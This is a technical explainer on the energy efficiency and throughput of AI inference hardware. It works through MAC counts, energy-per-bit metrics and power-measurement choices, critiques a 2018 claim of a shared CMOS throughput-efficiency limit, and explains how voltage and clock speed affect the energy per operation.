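# Energy Efficiency and Throughput in AI Inference Hardware

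## What do energy per bit and throughput measure, and how do the four kinds of chip differ?

AI inference hardware consists of the chips that run neural networks after training. Throughput is the work a chip completes per second, and energy efficiency is the work it completes per joule of electricity. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and the power capacity of AI data centres had reached tens of gigawatts by late 2025.

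Four kinds of chip run neural-network inference. A CPU is the general-purpose processor in every computer. A GPU began as a graphics chip and performs thousands of similar calculations at once. An ASIC is built for one class of task, here inference, and a neuromorphic chip imitates the layout of the brain. All four use CMOS, the standard silicon transistor technology. In *Biological plausibility and stochasticity in scalable VO2 active memristor neurons*, Yi, Tsang and colleagues (2018) surveyed chips that classify images and found that GPUs led on throughput and neuromorphic chips on efficiency. They also suggested that the product of throughput and efficiency has the same upper limit for every CMOS processor. Testing this requires a task that all four kinds of chip can perform, usually image classification with a convolutional neural network (CNN).

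### What an image classifier computes

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a set of numbers called activations, computes weighted sums of them using weights fixed during training, and passes the results on. Every weighted sum consists of multiply-accumulate operations (MACs), each of which multiplies one activation by one weight and adds the product to a running total.

In a convolutional layer the weights form small filters, and the chip applies each filter at every position of the picture. Take a picture of nine pixels, dark on the left and bright on the right, and a filter of four weights:

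```
picture       filter       output
0  0  9       -1  1        0  18
0  0  9       -1  1        0  18
0  0  9
```

The filter first covers the four zeros in the top left corner and outputs 0. One step to the right, it covers 0, 9, 0 and 9, and outputs (−1 × 0) + (1 × 9) + (−1 × 0) + (1 × 9) = 18. So this filter responds to an edge from dark to bright. It performs four MACs at each of four positions, or 16 in total, and uses each of its four weights four times.

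The network then applies a non-linear function, commonly ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. An edge from bright to dark, which would give −18, therefore becomes zero in this output. Many networks then shrink the output by pooling, for example by keeping the largest value in each two-by-two block. Later layers apply their filters to the outputs of earlier ones, combining edges into shapes. The last one to three layers are usually fully connected, so every output depends on every input. They produce one score per class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score.

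Real layers repeat the same arithmetic on a larger scale. AlexNet won the 2012 contest on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its first layer has 96 filters, each with 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights, covering 11 × 11 pixels in three colours. The filters move four pixels at a time, which gives 55 × 55 = 3,025 positions, so the layer needs 3,025 × 96 × 363, or about 105 million, MACs. *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (Sze, Chen and colleagues, 2017) counts 724 million MACs and 61 million weights for the whole network. ResNet-50, from the family of networks that won in 2015, needs 3.9 billion MACs but only 25.5 million weights.

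Precision is the number of bits that represent each weight or activation. Arithmetic on fewer bits takes less energy. An 8-bit integer multiplication can take a sixth of the energy of a 16-bit floating-point one, according to a figure cited by Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*. Common formats for AI have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, according to Epoch AI.

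Batch size is the number of images the network processes together, and latency is the time from submitting an image to receiving its result. High throughput does not imply low latency. A system that receives 30 frames per second and waits for a batch of 100 takes more than three seconds to return the result for the first frame.

### How each chip carries out the sums

Every MAC reads a weight, an activation and a running total, and writes the new total back. If all these reads and writes went to DRAM, the large memory outside the processor, AlexNet would need nearly 3 billion DRAM accesses per image. The best possible reuse of data inside the chip cuts that to 61 million, one for each weight. According to Sze and colleagues, a DRAM access can use up to several orders of magnitude more energy than the arithmetic. Much of the difference between the four kinds of chip is therefore in where they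 keep the weights.

A CPU keeps the network's data in DRAM and copies what it is using into caches, small fast memories on the chip. Its cores rearrange the convolution into a multiplication of two matrices and compute it with vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once. A CPU can run any network or any other program, but its circuitry for predicting branches, reordering instructions and managing caches draws power without multiplying anything. The Intel Haswell server processor in Google's 2015 data centres had 18 cores and a peak of 2.6 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

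A GPU also fetches weights from DRAM, but over a much faster connection, and it spreads the matrix multiplication over thousands of threads that execute the same instructions on different data. It remains programmable, but small or irregular jobs leave much of it idle. Its on-chip memory can also be too small to hold a model's weights. At 8 bits per weight, ResNet-50 occupies 25.5 megabytes, which would fit in the Haswell's 51 MiB of on-chip memory but not in the 8 MiB on one processor die of Nvidia's K80, a GPU from the same period. When the weights fit, a chip can load them once instead of fetching them repeatedly from DRAM. *Efficient Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes the resulting savings in time and energy as huge.

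Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is an ASIC built around a systolic array, a grid of 256 by 256 MAC units that pass data directly to their neighbours. To apply the edge filter above, a column of four units holds the filter's four weights, one in each. The pixels 0, 9, 0 and 9 enter from the side, each one clock tick after the one above it. The first unit computes −1 × 0 and passes 0 down. The second adds 1 × 9 and passes down 9, the third adds nothing, and the fourth adds another 9 and outputs 18. Meanwhile, the first unit has started on the next patch of the picture, and a neighbouring column, which holds another filter, reuses the same pixels one tick later. During this process, no unit reads its weight or the running total from memory.

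A systolic array takes time to fill and drain. *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array* (2018) gives the time to pass B inputs through an N-by-N array as 2N + B clock cycles. When N is 256, a single patch takes 513 cycles, while the 3,025 patches of AlexNet's first layer take 3,537, or about 1.2 cycles each. Convolutions suit this design because one image supplies many patches that use the same weights.

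The TPU stores its full set of weights in off-chip DRAM and loads them in 64 KiB tiles, while activations stay in a 24 MiB on-chip buffer. Control logic takes up only 2% of the die, but the chip supports only about a dozen instructions and works well only on layers that fill its grid of MAC units. In one of the two CNNs that Jouppi and colleagues tested, some layers had so few channels that about half the MAC units held no useful weights even while the grid was running, and the chip reached 14.1 trillion operations per second out of a possible 92 trillion. The host CPU has to run any operation that an ASIC doesn't support.

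GPUs and ASICs have since become less distinct, because Nvidia's GPUs now contain matrix units too. *A Computational Model for Tensor Core Units* (2019) describes these units as systolic, like the TPU's, except that the weights move through the unit along with the activations, while in the TPU the weights stay in place.

A neuromorphic chip usually stores each artificial neuron's weights in memory cells, called synapses, beside the neuron rather than in a distant memory. In many designs, a neuron sends out a brief pulse, called a spike, only when its weighted sum crosses a threshold, so inactive parts of the network use little energy. The network's weights must fit in the chip's synapses. *Benchmarking Physical Performance of Neural Inference Circuits* (Nikonov and Young, 2019) uses a nominal chip with 64 cores of 256 neurons and 256 synapses per neuron. That makes 4.2 million weights, about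 a sixth of what ResNet-50 needs. An ordinary CNN must also be converted to use spikes, which adds overhead, and *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (Xu, Banerjee and Gupta, 2025) notes that the energy advantage shrinks as spikes become more frequent.

### From images per second to energy per bit

Test results for image classifiers usually come as images per second and watts. To compare chips that ran on pictures of different sizes, one can count the bits of the raw picture. An 8-bit colour picture has 8 bits each for red, green and blue, hence 24 per pixel:

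bits per image = width × height × 24

energy per bit = power ÷ (images per second × bits per image)

Suppose a chip draws 120 watts and classifies 1,000 pictures per second, each 250 by 200 pixels. At 24 bits per pixel, each picture holds 1.2 million bits, so the chip's throughput is 1.2 billion bits per second. Dividing power by throughput gives the energy per bit, here 100 nanojoules per bit (nJ/bit), where lower is better. The inverse, 10 million bits per joule, is the chip's energy efficiency. Yi and colleagues believe that the product of throughput and energy efficiency, called the throughput-efficiency product, has a ceiling.

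Energy per bit counts the bits of input data, regardless of the precision of the chip's arithmetic. A chip that switches from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic still receives 24 bits per pixel, so its energy per bit falls only if it runs faster or draws less power.

Energy per bit is useful mainly because it accounts for image size. A 32 × 32 image holds one forty-ninth as many bits as a 224 × 224 image, and convolutional work grows roughly in proportion to the number of pixels. A chip running a given network can therefore process far more images per joule when the images are small, and energy per bit removes most of that advantage.

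### Work per input bit

Energy per bit does not correct for differences between networks. The MAC counts below come from Sze and colleagues, and the bit counts come from the image sizes, at 8 bits per pixel for LeNet-5's greyscale digit images.

| Network | Input | Input bits | MACs per image | MACs per input bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 28 × 28, grey | 6,272 | 341 thousand | 54 |
| AlexNet | 227 × 227 | 1.24 million | 724 million | 585 |
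| GoogLeNet | 224 × 224 | 1.20 million | 1.43 billion | 1,190 |
| ResNet-50 | 224 × 224 | 1.20 million | 3.9 billion | 3,240 |
| VGG-16 | 224 × 224 | 1.20 million | 15.5 billion | 12,900 |

ResNet-50 performs 5.5 times as many multiply-accumulate operations (MACs) per input bit as AlexNet, counting only the bits in the crop each network processes. ImageNet pictures measure 256 × 256 pixels, and AlexNet processes a 227 × 227 crop. Counting the whole picture gives 460 MACs per bit for AlexNet and lowers the energy per bit by 21%, although the chip does the same computation. Counting whole pictures for both networks gives a ratio of 5.4, but comparing AlexNet's whole picture with ResNet-50's crop raises it to 7.

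On Eyeriss, a research ASIC, measured energy per bit was about 43 times higher for VGG-16's convolutional layers than for AlexNet's. The chip ran AlexNet's layers on four images in 115.3 milliseconds at 278 milliwatts, or 6.5 nJ/bit, and VGG-16's on three images in 4.3 seconds at 236 milliwatts, or about 280 nJ/bit. VGG-16's layers required about 24 times as many MACs per bit, and each MAC used nearly twice as much energy. MAC counts are an imperfect guide to energy because layers of different shapes reuse their data to different degrees. *Designing Energy-Efficient Convolutional Neural Networks using Energy-Aware Pruning* (2016) estimates that GoogLeNet uses twice as much energy as AlexNet, and ResNet-50 3.3 times as much as GoogLeNet. By those estimates, ResNet-50 uses 6.6 times AlexNet's energy for 5.4 times its MACs.

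The distortion is worse in the throughput-efficiency product, because input bits count in both throughput and efficiency. A chip that performed the same MACs per second at the same power on both networks would score about 30 times higher with AlexNet than with ResNet-50. Yet ResNet-50, which requires more computation, is more accurate. When tested on a single crop of each image, its top five predictions omit the correct class 7.0% of the time, compared with 19.8% for AlexNet.

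Images per joule is a better measure than energy per bit when every chip runs the same network at the same image size. The two are then equivalent, but images per joule is easier to read and counts classified images, which are what users want. Like energy per bit, it is unreliable for comparing chips that run different networks, and so is images per second. On the TPU, for example, Jouppi and colleagues recorded 360,000 inferences per second with a small network and 4,700 with an 89-layer CNN.

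Trillions of operations per second per watt (TOPS/W) counts arithmetic operations, with each MAC as two. On this measure Eyeriss scores 0.17 with AlexNet and 0.09 with VGG-16, so most of the 43-fold gap disappears. That makes TOPS/W the most useful of these measures for judging arithmetic circuits. However, vendors tend to advertise the peak, at whichever precision they choose, as Semiconductor Engineering's *One More Time* warns. The TPU's peak of 92 TOPS, at the 40 watts it drew when busy, comes to 2.3 TOPS/W. At the 14.1 TOPS it achieved on the 89-layer CNN, the same power would give 0.35. *How to Evaluate Deep Neural Network Processors* (Sze, Chen and colleagues, 2020) is subtitled "TOPS/W (alone) Considered Harmful".

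### Where to measure the power

All of these efficiency measures depend on power, and the power figure depends on which components are measured. A reading for the chip alone can leave out the DRAM. Sze and colleagues point out that a designer could build a processor containing only multipliers and report very low chip power, even though the whole system used much more because of memory traffic outside the chip.

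A board-level power reading includes the power used by the memory and voltage regulators. *An Analysis of Deep Neural Network Models for Practical Applications* (Canziani, Culurciello and Paszke, 2016) measured a Jetson TX1, a small Nvidia board, with a current probe and an oscilloscope. Meters that took 2 or 12 readings per second were too slow to catch the rapid swings in current. The board drew 1.30 watts idle and about 11.8 more under full load, whichever network it ran. Leaving out the idle power would make the board look 11% more efficient.

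Power measured at the wall socket also includes the host CPU, the fans and the losses in the power supply, which can change a comparison considerably. In Google's measurements, a busy TPU drew 40 watts and a busy K80 die drew 98. Dividing each whole server's power by its number of accelerator dies raises these figures to 96 and 124 watts. The TPU server delivered 25 to 29 times the K80 server's performance per watt when the host's power was excluded, and 14 to 16 times when it was included. The first range is useful for comparing chip designs, and the second for estimating electricity bills.

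Wall power is the stricter standard, and MLPerf Power, an industry benchmark, is designed to measure the full system, though its organisers have to compromise for very small and very large systems. *MLPerf Power* (Tschand, Rajan and colleagues, 2024) reports that certified wall meters become less accurate with power adapters under 75 watts, and that a reading on a small device may include a Wi-Fi radio that can't be switched off. For training clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs, the organisers rely on counters inside the hardware and on estimates for the network switches. Cooling remains an unsolved problem because an air-cooled server's meter reading includes its fans, while a liquid-cooled server's reading leaves out the pumps, which are part of the building.

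Losses in power conversion alone can outweigh a modest difference in energy use between two chips. In Synopsys' *Energy-Efficient AI*, Avinash Mani of the chip developer MatX says that 15% to 25% of the power supplied to a rack is lost before it reaches the chips. At a 20% loss, a chip that draws 80 nJ/bit at its pins draws 100 nJ/bit at the rack, excluding the host and cooling.

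## Where does the claim of a shared limit come from?

Yi and colleagues at HRL Laboratories proposed the limit in a paper on artificial neurons made of vanadium dioxide. Most of the paper is about materials and circuits. The evidence for the limit is a single chart in the supplement comparing the speed and efficiency of silicon chips.

### The survey and its wording

The chart has eleven points: six for GPUs, two for CPUs, two for ASICs and one for a neuromorphic chip. The lowest energy per bit, 6.7 nJ/bit, is for TrueNorth, IBM's neuromorphic chip. The best GPU, the Tegra X1 on the small Jetson TX1 board, uses 48.4 nJ/bit, roughly seven times as much as TrueNorth. The best CPU, Intel's Core i7 6700K, uses 509.7 nJ/bit, roughly ten times as much as the Tegra X1.

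TrueNorth is also the slowest, taking in 31 million bits per second (Mbit/s). Yi and colleagues compare this with about 20 Mbit/s for a human operator. In the caption, they give no numbers for TPUv2, the second generation of Google's Tensor Processing Unit, and say only that its best performance is comparable to that of the GPUs.

A dotted line on the chart marks the proposed limit. If the product of throughput and efficiency can't exceed some value K, making a chip at the limit ten times faster must make it ten times less efficient.

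Yi and colleagues word this claim more cautiously in the supplement than in the paper itself. In the supplement's caption, they call the line a "speculated empirical boundary", "possibly" due to the physics of silicon transistors. In the paper's introduction, they write that "a universal boundary looks to exist" for all CMOS processors, whatever their architecture, and that device physics is the "likely" cause. In the abstract, they call the trade-off a "performance-efficiency dilemma" that Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors, may not overcome. The caption's wording fits the evidence better, because an empirical boundary is drawn around data points, and the chart has few.

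### Rebuilding the points

Two of the survey's sources are enough to reproduce all three records. NVIDIA's *GPU-Based Deep Learning Inference* (2015) tests AlexNet on two of the company's own GPUs and a closely related network on two Intel CPUs. It reports results for each chip with large batches and with single images, and the survey uses the single-image results.

Yi and colleagues count 65,536 pixels per ImageNet picture, the full 256 × 256, which at 24 bits per pixel makes 1,572,864 bits. With 16-bit arithmetic, the Tegra X1 classified 67 images per second at 5.1 watts:

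throughput = 67 × 1,572,864 = 105 Mbit/s

energy per bit = 5.1 W ÷ 105 Mbit/s = 48.4 nJ/bit

throughput-efficiency product = throughput² ÷ power = 2.2 × 10¹⁵ bit²/(J·s)

The TrueNorth result comes from *Convolutional Networks for Fast, Energy-Efficient Neuromorphic Computing* (Esser, Merolla and colleagues, 2016). The chip alone used 204.4 milliwatts while classifying 1,249 images per second. The images came from CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of 32 × 32 colour pictures, so each holds only 24,576 bits.

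The table applies the same arithmetic to TrueNorth and to all of NVIDIA's AlexNet results at batch size 1.

| Chip | Arithmetic | Images/s | Power (W) | Mbit/s | nJ/bit | Product (10¹⁵ bit²/(J·s)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth | 1-bit activations | 1,249 | 0.204 | 30.7 | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Tegra X1 | 16-bit | 67 | 5.1 | 105 | 48.4 | 2.2 |
| Tegra X1 | 32-bit | 47 | 5.5 | 73.9 | 74.4 | 0.99 |
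| Titan X (GPU) | 32-bit | 405 | 164 | 637 | 257 | 2.5 |
| Core i7 6700K | 32-bit | 62 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 510 | 0.19 |
| Xeon E5-2698 v3 (CPU) | 32-bit | 76 | 111.7 | 120 | 934 | 0.13 |

Measuring throughput in bits instead of images changes which chip is faster. TrueNorth classified three times as many images per second as the Titan X, but TrueNorth ran on CIFAR-10 and the Titan X on ImageNet, whose images each hold 64 times as many bits. TrueNorth is therefore 21 times slower in bits per second.

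The two GPUs provide the best support for a shared limit. At 16 bits, the Titan X has six times the throughput of the Tegra X1 but uses 5.3 times as much energy per bit, so their products of throughput and energy efficiency differ by only 14%. TrueNorth has a very different design, yet its product is within about a factor of two of both. The CPUs' products are less than a tenth of the GPUs', which is consistent with a limit but doesn't help locate it.

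However, the close match between the GPUs depends on comparing 16-bit arithmetic on the Tegra X1 with 32-bit arithmetic on the Titan X. When both use 32 bits, the Titan X's product is 2.5 times the Tegra X1's.

### Where the 3.8 kilowatts come from

To illustrate the limit, Yi and colleagues estimate that a GPU would need about 3.8 kilowatts to classify high-definition video as fast as it arrives. A 1080p video at 60 frames per second carries 1,920 × 1,080 × 24 × 60 bits per second, or 2.99 Gbit/s. They describe the power figure as extrapolated but don't show the calculation in the caption.

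The following is a reconstruction. Suppose the throughput-efficiency product always equals K. A chip with throughput T then has an efficiency of K ÷ T bits per joule, and its power is its throughput divided by its efficiency:

power = T ÷ (K ÷ T) = T² ÷ K

Power therefore rises with the square of speed. A power of 3,800 watts and a T of 2.99 Gbit/s give K = 2.35 × 10¹⁵ bit²/(J·s). This value lies between the products for the Tegra X1 and the Titan X, and the average of those two products would give 3,830 watts. Yi and colleagues probably extrapolated from these GPUs, or from a line passing close to them.

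That K can't be the upper limit for every chip in the survey, because TrueNorth's product is about twice as high. A limit that includes TrueNorth needs a K of at least 4.6 × 10¹⁵, which would halve the estimate to 1.9 kilowatts. With the lower K, the same formula gives about 69 kilowatts for 4K video, which has a bit rate of 12.7 Gbit/s according to Yi and colleagues.

Nobody would need to build such a chip, because the square law applies to a single processor that has to become faster. Five Titan X cards could share the frames. At the speed and power in the table, they would handle 3.19 Gbit/s and draw 820 watts. Adding cards doesn't change the energy per bit, so power grows only in proportion to throughput. A single Titan X may even be enough, since it exceeded the 1080p bit rate at 227 watts in NVIDIA's own tests with batches of 128 images.

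The estimate also assumes that the network examines every pixel. At 2.99 Gbit/s, each second of video contains as many bits as 1,900 ImageNet pictures, or about 32 per frame. Finding small objects in a large frame may require that much detail. A system that needs only one label per frame can first shrink each frame to AlexNet's input size, leaving 60 small images to classify per second. The Tegra X1 classified 67 such images per second at 5.1 watts.

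### The survey's role in the case for memristors

A memristor is a two-terminal component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. A passive memristor keeps its resistance when the power is off, so it can store a weight, like a synapse. An active memristor loses its state but can amplify a signal. Yi and colleagues combined pairs of active memristors into circuits that fire spikes like neurons. They want to build a neural network from the two kinds of memristor, without transistors.

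The survey gives a reason to abandon the transistor. GPUs and neuromorphic chips have very different architectures, so if both run into the same limit, the cause may be the transistors they share. Better designs might be enough if the inefficiency of GPUs and the slowness of neuromorphic chips were separate problems. Yi and colleagues suggest in the abstract that shrinking the transistor may not help either, which makes replacing it the natural next step.

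The shared boundary is weak evidence for a limit set by transistor physics, because the test conditions could produce a similar pattern. A large GPU that receives one image at a time has trouble keeping all its processors busy, so the fastest chips in the survey lose efficiency for a reason unrelated to transistors. Separating the two explanations would require results for the same chips under conditions that suit them, or a physical argument that predicts the value of K.

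Yi and colleagues also argue, independently of the survey, that silicon circuits need many transistors to imitate biological neurons. They cite an earlier CMOS neuron with nearly 1,300 logic gates that reproduced 11 kinds of firing behaviour on its own and another 9 when two or three such neurons were combined. Their vanadium dioxide circuits reproduced 23, using two memristors and four or five resistors and capacitors each. This is the paper's main experimental result, and it would hold even if the boundary turned out to be wrong.

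The paper has no memristor chip to compare with the silicon ones. Yi and colleagues tested neurons made of memristors on a wafer, wired through coaxial cables to separate resistors and capacitors. They simulated a circuit with one neuron and one synapse, but no image classifier. In other simulations, neurons smaller than 3 square micrometres used less energy per spike than the human brain, which they estimate uses 5.6 femtojoules. Converting energy per spike into energy per input bit requires knowing how many spikes a network needs to classify an image. Yi and colleagues note that a network's power also depends on its firing rate, the resistance of its synapses and the number of synapses per neuron. So even a firm limit on silicon wouldn't show whether memristors could exceed it.

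### Eleven points as a sample

An upper limit drawn from a survey can be no higher than the survey's best results, and adding more chips can only raise it. With only eleven data points, one good result could raise the limit substantially.

Such results already existed in the paper that supplied the TrueNorth point. Esser and colleagues tested the chip on eight collections of images and sounds, of which Yi and colleagues used only CIFAR-10. On colour photographs of house-number digits, the same 32 × 32 pixels in size, TrueNorth classified 2,526 images per second at 256.5 milliwatts. That is 62 Mbit/s at 4.1 nJ/bit, more efficient than the survey's record and twice as fast. The product is 15 × 10¹⁵, more than three times the CIFAR-10 value and over six times the K used to calculate the 3.8 kilowatts. A limit set by device physics shouldn't depend on what the images show, although CIFAR-10 is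 a reasonable choice for a survey of object recognition because digits are an easier task.

The choice of network has a similar effect on the GPUs. NVIDIA also ran GoogLeNet, which does about twice as much arithmetic per image as AlexNet, at batch size 1. The Titan X classified 138 images per second at 119 watts, and the Tegra X1 classified 33 at 4 watts with 16-bit arithmetic. Counting 65,536 pixels per image as before, the Titan X's product drops from 2.5 to 0.40 × 10¹⁵ and the Tegra X1's from 2.2 to 0.67 × 10¹⁵, which puts the Tegra X1 ahead. The chips are the same in both tests, so a boundary drawn from AlexNet results depends on the network as well as the hardware.

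Counting whole pictures also inflates the GPUs' results. According to NVIDIA, AlexNet's input is 224 × 224 pixels, but the survey uses 256 × 256 for the GPUs, which raises their throughput by 31% and their product by 71%. With the smaller count, the product is 1.3 × 10¹⁵ for the Tegra X1 and 1.5 × 10¹⁵ for the Titan X. TrueNorth, which received whole pictures, has a product about three times as high as either.

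The ASIC points are harder to defend. For TPUv2, Yi and colleagues cite a comparison by Elmar Haußmann, co-founder of RiseML. Feldman (2018), in *Google Expands Its GPU Cloud Options*, describes it as a test of training, in which a Google board with four TPU chips ran ResNet-50 against four of NVIDIA's V100 GPUs. Training an image classifier takes more work per image than inference, because the system must also calculate its errors and adjust the weights. ResNet-50 also does several times as much arithmetic per bit as AlexNet. Both differences would lower the TPU's score. However, if the point represents the whole board, its product of throughput and efficiency is four times that of one chip, since four chips have four times the throughput at the same efficiency. TPUv2's position near the GPUs is therefore weak evidence of how the two would compare on the same task.

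The caption does not name the other ASIC. It may be the accelerator that Ovtcharov, Ruwase and colleagues built at Microsoft and described in *Accelerating Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Specialized Hardware*, since Yi and colleagues cite that paper. If so, it isn't an ASIC, because it runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure after manufacture.

Most of the measurements come from companies testing their own products. IBM measured TrueNorth, and NVIDIA measured its own GPUs and the CPUs of its competitor Intel. NVIDIA's engineers disclosed their methods, and some of their choices helped Intel. They ran the CPUs with Intel's optimised software, which supported only CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet that needs slightly less computation. The GPUs ran networks with random weights on artificial images of constant value, although the survey's caption refers to ImageNet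 pictures. NVIDIA reports that power use in these runs closely matched that in its internal tests with real images and trained weights.

The power figures were obtained differently for each processor. For the Titan X, NVIDIA measured the whole graphics card but not the computer's CPU. For the Tegra X1, it measured the processor and memory at the input to their voltage regulators. For the Core i7, it measured after the regulators and assumed a 20% loss in them, which raised the figure from about 40 watts to 49.7. The Xeon's figure came from a software utility. These differences could not explain a tenfold gap between a CPU and a GPU, but errors of 10% or 20% could create or erase the close match between the two GPUs.

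Finally, the Tegra X1's place on the chart depends partly on the clock setting NVIDIA chose. The chip can run at up to 998 MHz, but the engineers set it to 690 MHz to bring its speed close to the Core i7's. A different setting would have changed both its throughput and its energy per bit.

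## Why can running a chip faster raise or lower the energy per operation?

Running a chip faster usually requires a higher supply voltage, which raises the energy of every operation. But it also lets the chip finish more operations per second, so the power it draws regardless of speed adds less energy to each one. NVIDIA's choice to run the Tegra X1 at 690 MHz instead of 998 MHz could therefore have made the chip look either more or less efficient.

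### Switching energy and voltage

A chip represents each bit as a voltage on a wire. Wires and transistors hold a small amount of charge, as a capacitor does, and the chip has to add or drain that charge whenever the bit changes. With capacitance C and supply voltage V, each change turns this much energy into heat:

energy per switch = ½ × C × V²

Energy per operation depends on the square of the voltage, so small reductions in voltage matter. In *Energy Efficiency and AI Hardware*, Dally (2023), NVIDIA's chief scientist, estimates that a chip uses half as much energy at 0.5 volts as at 0.7 volts, and a quarter as much as at 1 volt. Dally puts the practical minimum at about 0.5 volts because chips become too slow below that.

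Lower voltage makes a chip slower because a transistor conducts less current when the voltage at its input is lower. Below a threshold voltage, Vt, almost no current flows. In the simplest model, the current above the threshold grows with (V − Vt)², and it has to move a charge proportional to V. Hence:

maximum speed ∝ (V − Vt)² ÷ V

When the supply voltage V is far above the threshold voltage Vt, the maximum clock speed is roughly proportional to V. Doubling the clock then takes about twice the voltage, so each operation uses about four times the energy. The chip also performs twice as many operations per second, so its power rises about eightfold. *GreenLLM* (Liu, Zapater and colleagues, 2025) uses this cubic relationship between clock speed and power as an approximation for GPUs. Doubling the number of arithmetic units at the same clock would only double the power, which is one reason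 GPUs have thousands of units running at moderate speeds.

Modern chips run closer to the threshold, where a given increase in speed takes less extra energy. *A 95.6-TOPS/W Deep Learning Inference Accelerator* describes an NVIDIA test chip from the 5-nanometre (5 nm) manufacturing generation (smaller numbers mean newer generations). According to a table Dally presents, the chip runs at 152 MHz on 0.46 volts and at 1,760 MHz on 1.05 volts. The higher voltage is 2.3 times the lower one, so switching takes 5.2 times the energy, but the clock runs 11.6 times faster. If speed were proportional to voltage, the same speedup would have raised the energy more than 130-fold.

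Fitting the speed formula to these two settings gives a threshold voltage of about 0.32 volts. Halving the clock from 1,760 to 880 MHz would then let the chip run at about 0.76 volts and save about half the switching energy per operation. The cube rule for power predicts a saving of three quarters.

The chip reached 95.6 TOPS/W at 0.46 volts on a benchmark layer and 38.6 TOPS/W at 0.67 volts on ResNet-50, a 2.5-fold difference. The difference in voltage accounts for a factor of 2.1. The rest may not be due to voltage, because the two tests ran different computations.

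### Leakage and other fixed power

Some current leaks through transistors even when they are off. Without this leakage, the most efficient chip would be the slowest one that still worked. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) puts the leakage at about 1 attojoule (10⁻¹⁸ joules) per transistor in 100 picoseconds, roughly the time a transistor takes to switch. Switching a gate takes at least 100 attojoules, so leakage adds little to the energy used by a transistor that switches constantly. But a transistor that is idle for 10 nanoseconds between switches leaks about 100 attojoules in that time, as much as the minimum energy for a switch. Most transistors in a large chip, especially those in its memory, are idle at any given moment.

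Other parts of the system also draw power regardless of how fast the processor runs. *Modeling and Chasing the Energy-Efficiency Sweet Spots in Modern GPUs* (Afzal, Li and Panzlaff, 2026) attributes about 27% of the power of the servers in one cluster to components other than the processors, such as fans, network cards and storage. A slower processor produces fewer results per second, so this power adds more energy to each result.

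### The U-shaped curve

Let W₀ be the fixed power, and suppose that switching power follows the cube rule, a × f³, where f is the clock frequency. Dividing the total by f gives the energy per clock cycle:

energy per cycle = W₀ ÷ f + a × f²

The fixed share, W₀ ÷ f, shrinks as the clock rises, while the switching share, a × f², grows. Their sum is a U-shaped curve. At its lowest point the slope is zero, so −W₀ ÷ f² + 2 × a × f = 0, which gives:

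a × f³ = W₀ ÷ 2

At the most efficient clock, switching therefore takes half as much power as the fixed part, or a third of the total.

For example, a chip might perform 10,000 operations per clock cycle and use a fixed 40 watts, plus 20 watts for switching at 1 GHz.

| Clock (GHz) | Switching power (W) | Total power (W) | Trillion operations/s | Energy per operation (pJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 40.3 | 2.5 | 16.1 |
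| 0.5 | 2.5 | 42.5 | 5 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 20 | 60 | 10 | 6.0 |
| 1.5 | 67.5 | 107.5 | 15 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 160 | 200 | 20 | 10.0 |

The chip uses the least energy per operation at 1 GHz. Running at half that speed uses 42% more, and running at twice that speed uses 67% more. Energy per operation changes fairly little near the minimum, so running at 1.5 GHz gives 50% more throughput for 19% more energy per operation.

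The product of this chip's throughput and efficiency peaks at about 1.6 GHz, where switching power is twice the fixed power, and falls on either side. Along the 2018 boundary, efficiency halves when speed doubles, which keeps the product constant. Under the cube rule, doubling an already high clock speed cuts efficiency to nearly a quarter, so voltage scaling alone doesn't explain the boundary's shape.

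Real GPUs depart from the smooth curve because their voltage can't fall below a fixed minimum. Afzal and colleagues tested four NVIDIA GPUs on molecular simulations and a stress test, and found that power rises in a straight line with the clock up to a transition frequency. In that range, a higher clock always reduces the energy per operation, because the voltage stays the same and the fixed power covers more work. Above the transition, their model adds a term a₂ × (f − fₜ)², where fₜ is the transition frequency and a₂ sets how steeply power grows. Solving the model for the most efficient clock gives:

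f* = √(fₜ² + W₀ ÷ a₂)

Afzal and colleagues use the simpler approximation √(W₀ ÷ a₂). Under the full formula, the optimum can't lie below the transition, and most of the measured optima were close to the transition. Both versions imply that a chip with more fixed power should run faster. The Intel server CPU in the same tests showed a nearly straight line over its whole range, so its clock speed had little effect on its energy per task.

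### Clock and power tests with image classifiers

In *Breakthrough edge AI inference performance using NorthPole in 3U VPX form factor*, Akopyan, Risk and colleagues varied the clock speed of IBM's NorthPole, an inference chip with memory distributed among its cores. They ran ResNet-50 at 25 to 400 MHz and YOLOv4, a network that locates objects in larger pictures, at 25 to 350 MHz. They estimated the throughputs at 25 and 50 watts for systems with those power limits, and measured the highest figure for each network. The power figures are for the whole board.

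| Network | Power (W) | Images/s | Images per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25 | 11,115 | 445 |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 31,574 | 631 |
| ResNet-50 | 65.9 | 40,340 | 612 |
| YOLOv4 | 25 | 225 | 9.0 |
| YOLOv4 | 50 | 621 | 12.4 |
| YOLOv4 | 73.5 | 969 | 13.2 |

Fixed power explains most of the rise in efficiency. If power grows in a straight line between 25 and 50 watts, the ResNet-50 figures imply a fixed power of about 11 watts, and the YOLOv4 figures imply almost the same. Eleven watts is nearly half of the board's power at 25 watts but about a sixth at 65.9 watts.

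The slight fall in efficiency at the top of the range is consistent with the increase in voltage. Excluding the fixed 11 watts, each ResNet-50 image takes 11% more energy at 65.9 watts than at 50 (1.35 millijoules compared with 1.22). Akopyan and colleagues raised the core voltage from 0.76 to 0.82 volts over the whole range, which would increase switching energy by 16%. But images per joule fell by only 3%, and that figure depends on the estimate at 50 watts. With YOLOv4, efficiency was still rising as the board approached the 75-watt limit of its slot.

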